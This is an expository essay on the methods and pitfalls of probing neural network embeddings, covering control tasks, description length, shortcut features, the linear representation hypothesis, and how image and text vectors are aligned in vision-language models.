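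Numbers can also be arranged according to a distinction they don't represent. A camera numbers its files in order, so if its owner takes all the horse photographs last, those have the highest numbers. One cut-off then separates them from the rest, even though nothing in the camera uses a high number as a sign of horses.

Most criticism of probing comes from research on language models, where probes predict grammatical properties of words. These criticisms also apply to images, some much more strongly than others.

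### When the probe learns the task

A flexible probe can learn almost any rule from its training labels, as long as the embeddings still distinguish one input from another. Its accuracy may then come more from the labels than from the embeddings. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare them to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials.

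Hewitt and Liang took embeddings from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. They then made up a control task. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew a part of speech at random and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

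selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the largest one could also learn 92.8% of a set of meaningless labels, so its success on the real ones is weaker evidence about ELMo. It has more than a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, presumably because a fairly small number of common words make up most of any text. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off parts of them during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. In a probe with two hidden layers, it reduced selectivity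 from 4.2 to 3.4.

Control tasks differ from the simpler shuffled-label baseline, in which researchers randomly reassign the labels across all the training examples. Chandhok and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their control, but they shuffled the labels image by image. Hewitt and Liang's labels are random but consistent, so a probe can learn them and apply them to new text, which is impossible with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label baseline does give the correct level of chance. If 70% of the photographs are positive, for example, a probe trained on shuffled labels can score about 70% by always answering "positive".

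A random-encoder baseline tests how much the encoder's training contributes. Researchers run the same probe on a network of the same design with untrained weights. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on parts of speech, against 96.3% when the layers that process context were untrained. Training those layers on billions of words therefore added only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer relied much less on recognising individual words.

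An untrained network does so well because it preserves much of the information in its input. For photographs, that would include colour, brightness and rough layout, which a centroid probe could use. Running the Bongard-OpenWorld puzzles through an untrained copy of Phi's encoder would show how much of the 84.0% can be achieved with such information alone.

A control task for images needs something that recurs across images, as words recur across sentences. For dog breeds, it could be the individual dog. A researcher would assign each dog a random breed label, train the probe on some photographs of each dog and test it on others. A high score would show that the probe can memorise individual dogs. That would matter if the same dogs appeared in the real task's training and test sets, but memorising would help much less if the test set contained only new dogs.

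Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) also criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that a lookup table is the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memory, since it is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech and would therefore count as the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. It argues that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, because a probe that could learn the task by itself would learn it from any representation.

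Hewitt and Liang's own figures indicate that embeddings affect how easily a probe memorises. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the same linear probe's accuracy on the control task, which was 71.2% with ELMo's first layer, 65.2% with the second and 75.7% with the untrained network. Selectivity is still useful for spotting a probe with too much capacity, but it doesn't isolate the probe's contribution.

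This objection mostly doesn't apply to the nearest-centroid probe, which fits no weights and receives only twelve labels per puzzle. The researchers could fit the data only through their choice of pooling method and probe. If ten probes guessed randomly and independently on 500 puzzles, the best would typically score about 53%, far below 84.0%. The objection applies more strongly to the BlindTest probes, because they learned from thousands of generated images and were tested on images from the same kind of generator.

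### Counting the effort in bits

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort in one quantity, measured in bits. They imagine two people who both have the embeddings, while only one of them, Alice, also has the labels and has to send them to the other, Bob. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. Bob also needs the probe, so its weights count towards the total:

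description length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the embedding of item i and yᵢ is its label. If the labels follow a clear pattern in the embeddings, a simple probe is enough, and it takes few bits to send. Arbitrary labels require an elaborate probe, which costs more.

In another version, called the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first block of labels without any model. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's probabilities to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. With K possible labels and t₁ items in the first block, the cost is

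L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their embeddings)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples makes the later blocks cheap.

Suppose 400 photographs show people either riding or repairing bicycles, and Alice sends the labels in blocks of 50, 50, 100 and 200. The first block takes 50 bits. With one encoder, the probe typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 after 50 examples, 0.9 after 100 and 0.95 after 200, so the remaining blocks take about 16, 15 and 15 bits, for a total of 96. With another encoder, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.8, and the total is about 220 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 400 photographs, but the first encoder makes the riders and repairers much easier to tell apart.

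Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Sending the labels without any model would have taken about 5,100 kilobits. These are the results with the version that sends the weights:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Description length: real | Description length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
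| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but their description length was over 60% greater. At layer 1, accuracy on the two sets of labels differed by under six points, while the description lengths differed by a factor of more than five. The training method also removed unneeded units from the probe, and for layer 1 it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real labels, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed the random starting point of the training, layers 1 and 2 swapped places in the accuracy ranking, but their description lengths stayed well apart.

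Description length also separates trained encoders from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. When the probe identified grammatical phrases from layer 1, it reached 86.4% accuracy with a description length of 603 kilobits for the trained encoder, compared with 77.6% and 877 kilobits for the untrained one.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) makes a related proposal to judge probes on both accuracy and complexity, because either is easy to game alone. A probe can be as simple as possible if it always gives the most common answer, or accurate on almost anything if it is a huge network. The centroid probe is close to the simplest possible. With twelve labels and no weights to send, its score is like an early point on the learning curve that the online code sums.

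However, a short description doesn't show what the probe detects. If riding usually takes place in fields, and an encoder records fields more prominently than riders, a probe that detects fields will have a shorter description than one that detects riding, and the measure will favor it.

### What an encoder cannot add

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They define probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the embedding R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

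I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the embedding, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For two equally common labels, H(T) is 1 bit. If the embedding determines the label, H(T | R) is 0 and the mutual information is also 1 bit.

A probe can only underestimate the mutual information between embeddings and labels, because its errors are counted as uncertainty that the embedding leaves about the label. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They also see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information in the embedding, since no probe could learn to predict the labels of new words without that information.

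This definition is awkward because a perfect probe would give the same result for any encoder that gives each input a unique embedding. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing can lose information but never add any, so an embedding can't contain more information about a label than the sentence or photograph it came from. If every input also has its own embedding, no information is lost, and the embedding contains exactly as much as the input. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this holds for BERT, a widely used language model. If so, a perfect probe of BERT would measure how well the sentences themselves determine the labels.

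Some images must share an embedding, because there are far more possible images than possible vectors. A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels takes about 2.7 million bits, while a pooled vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16,384. In practice, though, two different photographs in a dataset will almost never have identical embeddings, so an unlimited probe could in principle identify the photograph from its embedding and look up the answer.

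The usual reply, which Alain and Bengio illustrate with their lion example, is that ease of extraction matters, not the amount of information. An encoder adds no information about riding, but it can put the existing information in a form that a simple probe can use.

Pimentel and colleagues accept this reply and call for a rigorous definition of ease, but don't attempt one. Their experiments show why one is needed. In six of eleven languages, they extracted slightly less information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText, which gives each word a fixed embedding regardless of context. In theory, BERT's embeddings can't contain less of this information, because they determine the word and therefore its fastText embedding. With limited training data, the probe had failed to extract some of it.

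Description length is one way to define how easily information can be extracted from an embedding, and the LSC is a cruder way. Both measure this for a particular probe, and the result may differ for the language model.

### Properties the task does not need

A property may be easy to extract from a network that doesn't use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training sentence encoders on a task for which a given property was useless. The task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or left it open. One version used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help with the decision.

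A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from these embeddings with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% when the encoder was trained on the same number of pairs of mixed tenses.

Much of the information about tense came from pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word embeddings instead, probing accuracy fell to 63.07% for the encoder whose training task didn't require tense and 63.75% for the encoder whose task did. Again, whether the task required tense made almost no difference.

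In a further test, the network had to compare the first letters of two strings made up of a's and b's. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect its presence well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information the task doesn't require.

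Image classifiers can retain information that conflicts with the labels they were trained on. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization During Memorization*, studied networks trained on data with some labels shuffled. The networks memorised the wrong labels and became worse at classifying new examples, but simple probes on their internal layers recovered the true classes considerably better than the networks' own outputs did. The probes' accuracy mostly peaked early in training. For many ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a quadratic probe did better than a linear one, so information about the true classes was present but not always in linear form.

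CLIP's embeddings may well encode things that no caption mentions and no answer depends on, such as whether the horizon is tilted. A successful probe for tilt would reveal nothing about how Phi answers questions.

But the objection concerns conclusions about what a network uses, and the comparison with written answers only requires knowing what the embeddings contain. Ravichander and colleagues note that when someone uses embeddings from one task for another, a probe can show what they contain, however it came to be there. This applies to vision-language models, because the language model uses the encoder's embeddings. If a probe can decode riding from the encoder's output, that information is available to the language model even if the encoder acquired it by accident. Determining whether the language model uses it requires interventions on the model.

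### Riders and fields

The most serious objection for Bongard problems is that the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the rule, like the blue water in the water polo puzzle. Suppose the rule is "riding a horse" and the negatives show people feeding, washing or leading horses. Suppose also that 80% of the riding photographs and 20% of the others are taken in open fields, and that the encoder records only the scenery, as (1, 0) for a field and (0, 1) for anywhere else.

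In a typical puzzle, five of the six positives and one of the six negatives show a field. The positive centroid then points in the direction (5, 1) and the negative centroid in the direction (1, 5). A query in a field has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the positive centroid and 0.20 to the negative centroid, so the probe classifies it as riding. It classifies a query in a stable yard as not riding. The probe is therefore right about only the 80% of queries that fit the pattern. In a few puzzles the examples happen not to show the pattern, which lowers the expected score to about 79%.

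An encoder that registered no actions would thus have a higher LSC on this rule than Phi's encoder has on Bongard-HOI (71.9%). The example's percentages are invented, but they don't require an extreme correlation.

The defences against the earlier objections don't help here. The centroid probe fits no weights, but it can still pick up a difference in scenery between two groups of six. It would also pass the other tests, because shuffling the labels would reduce its score to 50% and its description length would be short. High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe memorised its answers, but a probe for fields can also be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

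Shuffling labels only among examples that share the shortcut feature does expose the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting a state's position. Control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which let them learn which positions were promising but nothing else. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

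In the horse example, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels among the field photographs and, separately, among the others. If 400 of 500 riding photographs and 100 of 500 photographs of other activities were taken in fields, 80% of the field photographs are labelled "riding" both before and after shuffling, though not necessarily the same ones. A probe that detects only fields therefore scores 80% with both the real and the shuffled labels, a difference of zero. Shuffling across all 1,000 photographs would instead have given a control score of 50% and a misleading difference of 30 points.

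Another test is to use only queries that break the pattern, such as a rider on a beach or someone feeding a horse in a field. The imaginary encoder's score would fall from 79% to about 1%, far below chance, because the scenery would suggest the wrong answer nearly every time. An encoder that recorded riding prominently enough would keep most of its score. Researchers could also paint over the horse and rider in every photograph. If the probe still did well, the evidence must have been in the surroundings.

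The Bongard datasets already offer some protection against shortcuts. Cropping removes most of the scenery in Bongard-HOI, and a shortcut should fail more often on the atypical queries in Bongard-OpenWorld. But cropping doesn't remove cues from posture or clothing. For example, people wear riding helmets much more often when riding a horse than when washing one. Phi's lower LSC on Bongard-HOI could mean that the dataset contains fewer shortcuts, or that actions are harder to encode than the more varied concepts in Bongard-OpenWorld.

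If a probe trained to distinguish riding from feeding relies on fields in the background, it has found real structure in the embeddings, but not the difference its labels describe. Surroundings are legitimate evidence up to a point, since people also use them when a photograph is blurred. But the probe's score doesn't show that the encoder distinguishes the two activities, because the encoder may distinguish only grass from gravel.

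### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists had a version of this argument before AI researchers did. They record the activity of many neurons, or of many small regions in a brain scan, while someone looks at pictures. They then train a classifier, usually linear, to predict from the activity what the person was looking at.

*Untangling Invariant Object Recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) made linear separability central to the theory of vision. A face produces a different pattern on the retina whenever it turns, moves closer or the lighting changes. If each pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per cell, all the views of one face form a curved surface. At the retina, the surfaces for different faces are tangled together like crumpled sheets of paper, and no hyperplane can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox argued that successive stages of visual processing flatten these surfaces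 and pull them apart, until a linear readout can identify the object.

Pimentel and colleagues' theorem does not undermine this account, because the account does not require the brain to add information. On this view, everything needed to recognise the face is already present at the retina, and vision changes its format. Linear separability is then close to a description of what the visual system achieves, as well as a convenient test.

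Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, objected to a principle that many of their colleagues relied on, which they called the decoder's dictum. According to this principle, if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. But a classifier can use any difference the recording equipment picks up, including differences that have no effect on the rest of the brain. Restricting the classifier to linear rules doesn't solve the problem, because other neurons may be capable of a linear readout without any of them performing the one the classifier uses.

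The two positions are more compatible than they look. DiCarlo and Cox describe a format that would make recognition easy, and Ritchie and colleagues argue that finding information in that format doesn't show that the brain uses it. They disagree mainly about how much a decoding result proves without further evidence.

Ritchie and colleagues suggested connecting the classifier to behaviour. If people respond faster to pictures whose neural patterns are far from the classifier's boundary, the boundary is probably related to how they decide. A similar test for Phi would check whether queries far from the midpoint between the centroids also produce a stronger preference for one of the two labels. A correlation would be encouraging but not conclusive, because clear photographs could be easy for both the probe and the language model for unrelated reasons.

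The objection from recording equipment is weaker for vision-language models than for brains. A brain scan combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and researchers often don't know which signals reach which areas. In a vision-language model, they can copy the exact vectors that the projector receives. The pooled average is an exception, since the model never has to compute it.

### What representation would require

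Philosophers have tried to specify what a network would need, beyond decodable information, to represent something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for a pattern of activity in a language model to represent a property of its input. In the case of riding a horse, they come to this:

- Information: the pattern carries information about whether someone is riding a horse.
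- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern can be wrong, indicating a rider when there isn't one.

A probe can give evidence for the information condition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) follows Harding in linking probes to an older tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If a probe sorts new photographs correctly under suitable controls for scenery, this shows that the embedding carries information about riding in this sense.

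But the condition is easy to meet, because almost everything carries some information about almost everything else, as Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. It represents the streets but not the ink, because people use it to find their way and nobody behaves differently because of the ink.

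A representation also has to be used for the information it carries. In another of Yetman's examples, someone soaks up spilled milk with the map, a use that has nothing to do with the street layout. Similarly, if deleting part of an embedding makes a model's answers worse, this doesn't yet show that the model was using the information about riding. The answers would have to change in the way we would expect if it had been using that information. Yetman adds that the use need not be successful. Someone who consistently reads a map upside down gets lost, but still has a map. A model that answers badly could therefore still have good representations.

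A probe can't establish that the model uses the decoded information in any way. Researchers train and run the probe outside the model, so it has no effect on the language model's answers.

Misrepresentation is the hardest condition to connect with a probe. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) follows one common usage, in which information is always true but a representation can be false. A stone in the sun and a thermometer next to it both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating it and can therefore be wrong.

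A probe's error may come from the embedding or from the probe itself. Suppose a photograph shows a man standing behind a saddled horse, and its embedding falls on the "riding" side of the probe's boundary. The encoder may have represented the man as riding, but the boundary could also be in the wrong place, or the probe could have been detecting the field behind him instead of riding. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how the language model uses the embedding. If the model describes a man on horseback, and changing only the part of the embedding that the probe associates with riding makes it describe a man on foot, there is good reason to say that the embedding misrepresented the scene.

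## What a failed linear probe shows

A low probe score could mean that the embeddings lack the information, or only that this probe can't extract it. Vompa and colleagues expect a low LSC when a model lacks the conceptual knowledge a puzzle requires, and they think the measure is useful mainly because it can distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge used poorly. But a linear probe can fail on embeddings that contain everything needed to apply the rule.

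### Four corners of a square

Suppose a photograph is a positive example if it shows both a dog and a ball, or neither. An encoder records the dog in one number and the ball in another, with 1 for present and −1 for absent. The positives are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negatives at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The negatives show exactly one of the two objects, a condition called exclusive-or (XOR).

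If all four corners are equally common, both groups have their centroid at (0, 0), so the centroid probe can't distinguish them. The line x + y = 1 does better, because it misclassifies only (−1, −1). No line gets all four right. A linear classifier w₁x + w₂y + b that did so would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where its values sum to 2b, so b would have to be positive. It would also have to be negative at the other two corners, where its values again sum to 2b, so b would have to be negative too.

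A trained probe would usually not reach even three out of four. With equal numbers of photographs at each corner, logistic regression fits best when every weight is zero, which gives every photograph a probability of 50%.

x and y still determine the class, since the product xy is 1 for every positive and −1 for every negative. If the encoder supplied this product as a third number, a flat boundary would separate the classes.

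A linear probe cannot learn the visual rule "the two shapes are the same" if the encoder records the left shape and the right shape separately. A circle on either side, for example, is equally common among positives and negatives. "More dots on the left than on the right" also compares the two sides, but if the encoder records the two counts as L and R, the rule is L − R > 0, which is linear. "The same number of dots on both sides" is not linear, because the positives are on the line L = R and there are negatives on both sides of it.

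The choice of labels can also create an exclusive-or, as it did for a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes on the model's internal vectors could tell black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Relabelling the discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, raised accuracy to 99% in a middle layer. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, so colour is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, as in the example of the dog and the ball. A researcher who had tried only the first labels might have concluded that the model did not clearly represent the board.

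### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who use linear probes often appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in embedding space. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features, while the weak version covers some. The weak version is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a failed case wasn't one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers specify one model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and state whether the claim concerns what a probe can decode or what the model uses.

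Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things that people mean by a linear representation:

- A concept is a direction. The step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman".
- A concept is a quantity that a linear probe can read.
- A concept is a handle for steering. Adding a fixed vector changes the output from male to female and leaves its other properties, such as the language, alone.

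They prove how these are connected in the last layer of a language model. There, the probability that word y follows context x is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the vector for the context and γ(y) is the output vector for the word. Comparing two words gives

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If the differences for all male–female pairs are positive multiples of one vector g, the log-odds for each pair are a positive multiple of λ(x) · g. A direction shared by the word pairs is therefore also a linear readout of the concept. Steering by adding a vector s to λ(x) raises these log-odds if s · g is positive. If s is also orthogonal to the English-to-French direction, the odds of "queen" over "king" rise, but the odds of "roi" over "king" don't change.

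The formula also suggests why training might favour linear codes. The model's last step is linear, so anything that shifts the odds between two words must be linearly readable by then. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses how this output rule and the usual training loss promote linear structure. CLIP's training has a similar last step, in which each caption acts as a linear classifier of images. This does little to make a rule linearly readable if captions rarely express it, such as "a dog and a ball or neither".

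The proofs don't extend to earlier layers. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. One speculative explanation is that linear codes take little computation to read. The training data may matter too, since in two language models the relation between countries and their capitals, which texts often mention together, was linear, but the relation between companies and their chief executives was not.

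Park and colleagues also point out that training on next words doesn't determine cosine similarities, which is a problem for probes based on them. Multiplying all the context vectors by an invertible matrix, and the word vectors by a matrix that compensates for it, changes the angles between vectors but leaves every probability the same. Multiplying by an invertible matrix also preserves linear separability, but it may change how the centroid probe classifies an example. In the velodrome example, where the setting outweighed the action, multiplying the second number by 20 would make the centroid probe classify the indoor rider correctly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

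### Seven days on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known counterexample to the strong version. The researchers found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months. GPT-2 was poor at calendar arithmetic, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do it. The researchers gave these two models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the vector for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the entire vector.

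A single day on the circle is still linearly separable from the others. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and is centred on the origin, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday and Sunday are about 51° away, so their x-coordinate is about 0.62, and the other days have lower x-coordinates. The line x = 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the rest. Vompa and colleagues use this point to argue that pulling embeddings towards a class prototype doesn't necessarily destroy a circular structure.

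But a straight line can cut off only a run of neighbouring days. It can separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. A line can produce 44 of the 128 possible divisions of the seven days into positives and negatives.

The centroid probe fails even on Monday. The other six days average to a point directly opposite Monday, so the boundary runs along the vertical axis and the probe also classifies Tuesday and Sunday as Monday.

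Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is linear in one sense, since it lies in a plane and two linear readouts are enough to recover a day's position. Their result refutes the claim that every concept has a single direction, but a linear probe can still be useful for concepts that lack one.

The circle may also not be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday towards Sunday, as if position on the circle encoded the time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the vector along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the days are seven separate states arranged in a ring. If so, each day would be easy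 to isolate, but Monday, Wednesday and Friday as a group would be as hard to separate from the other days as before.

Other codes are harder for linear probes. Lee and colleagues mention a recurrent network that records a word's position in a sequence in concentric layers, like an onion. Two concentric rings share a centre, so the centroid probe fails on them for the same reason it fails on the square.

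### Stronger probes

A probe with one hidden layer can solve the square with just two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x + y − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −x − y − 1)

h₁ is 1 at (1, 1), h₂ is 1 at (−1, −1), and both are 0 at the other two corners, so the rule h₁ + h₂ > 0.5 classifies every photograph correctly. If a linear probe scored 50% on new images and a probe like this one scored 98%, the embeddings would contain the information in non-linear form.

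A nonlinear probe is more flexible than a linear one but needs many more labels. With embeddings of 1,024 numbers, a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units has 102,601 parameters, about a hundred times as many as a linear probe, so control tasks and description lengths matter more.

A multilayer probe may even perform the computation that the experiment was meant to test for in the encoder. Suppose an encoder represents each of two shapes but not whether they match. A multilayer probe that succeeded at "same shape" would then be making the comparison itself, and its score would show only that the encoder had provided the information needed to make it.

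Another way to strengthen a probe is to let it select patches instead of averaging them all. An attention probe learns a vector u, uses it to give each patch vector xᵢ a weight aᵢ, and applies a linear classifier to the weighted average z:

aᵢ = exp(u · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · xⱼ)

z = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ

The toothbrush affects only 4 of 256 patches. If each of those patches scored 6 and every other patch scored 0, their combined weight would rise from 1.6% to 86%. Scoring the patches adds only 1,024 parameters, but it makes the probe nonlinear because the weights depend on the image.

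A simpler method is to classify every patch separately and call the photograph positive if any patch is positive, but this can produce many false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of patches without a toothbrush, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one patch in 92% of photographs without a toothbrush. Errors on neighbouring patches tend to coincide, which lowers the figure, but the threshold still has to be much stricter than for a single vector.

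Neither method can establish from a single patch that a man is to the left of a horse. A probe could test this by computing one weighted average for the man and another for the horse, then comparing the positions recorded in them. This would be a useful test for LLaVA-1.5 13B, whose answers scored more than 20 points higher than the pooled probe on spatial relations.

### Why an unlimited probe would find everything

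A strong enough probe would succeed at everything, at least on text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that when a standard language model's initial weights are random, it gives different prompts different vectors at the last position with probability 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors for two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is very smooth (real-analytic), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that random weights have zero probability of landing on it. Some choice of weights always separates the two prompts, which rules out the first possibility. The paper also shows that ordinary training steps have zero probability of moving the weights onto that set.

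Nikolaou and colleagues tested six models and found no two identical vectors in about 5 billion comparisons between prompts. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at all its positions by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument about perfect probes therefore applies to these models too. An unrestricted probe could compute anything that follows from the prompt, such as whether a number in it is prime. It would do equally well on a model with random weights, since the theorem also holds before training. A linear probe's score is informative because the probe can fail, and its failure shows that a classifier this simple can't recover the distinction.

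Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". This doesn't carry over to photographs, because their theorem starts from a sequence of tokens and a photograph has to pass through an encoder first. They leave vision models as an open problem. Vompa and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that the complete input is preserved, but the theorem can't show what the encoder kept. If the software shrinks a photograph until the lettering on a sign becomes a grey smear, no classifier can recover the words from the embeddings.

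Even in text models, the vectors for different prompts can be very close together. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001, so a little noise could make them indistinguishable in practice.

A probe can also fail because of a fault in the measurement. In one set of Vompa and colleagues' results, the centroid probe scored exactly 50.0% on Gemma 3 4B's final embeddings for both Bongard datasets. It still scored 50.0% after training had made the model's written answers much more accurate. The cause was a software problem that newer versions of the libraries removed.

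### Reading images through words

Some probes use text instead of labelled images to set their boundary. A researcher can compare an image vector with CLIP's vector for the caption "a person riding a bicycle", or, as VELens does, multiply the image vector by the matrix a language model uses to choose words. These methods work only if image and text vectors are arranged in compatible ways.

*Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that no linear transformation can align the two. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, give a detailed argument for the same conclusion. Let vᵢ be the image vector for concept i, averaged over several photographs, and wᵢ its text vector. A linear map that sends every vᵢ to its wᵢ exists exactly when,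 for all numbers aᵢ,

if Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0, then Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

For example, if the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the same must be true of the text vectors.

Gideoni and colleagues first compared the similarity of two photographs with the similarity of their captions. One pair of street scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96 as images but only 0.44 as captions. Across the dataset, the typical discrepancy between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models. They then tested the models on 15,455 analogies, such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK. The right answer was among the top ten candidates more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every vision model.

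These results don't prove that no linear map exists. Different similarities rule out only maps that preserve distances, as the paper acknowledges. The analogies hold only approximately even in text, while the theorem requires exact equality. They also involve only 746 concepts. If the image vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least 746 dimensions, an exact linear map always exists, for the same reason that a hyperplane can separate any twelve photographs. But that map would be useless for new concepts, which are the subject of Gideoni and colleagues' stronger evidence.

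Researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with an image encoder that had never been trained on text, and removed several concepts from the image-text pairs used to connect the encoder to the language model. The encoder could already classify these concepts, and the language model could already use the words for them. The combined model named them in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the training data included them. When shown a pizza, it described a "large, round pie with a crust".

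The visual details had reached the language model, but not in a form that led it to write "pizza". A probe based on the word might therefore fail on these image vectors, while a probe trained on photographs of pizzas would probably succeed. So image vectors may contain a concept even when a word-based probe can't detect it. VELens may likewise attribute a few errors to missing evidence when the evidence is present but the word matrix doesn't pick it up.

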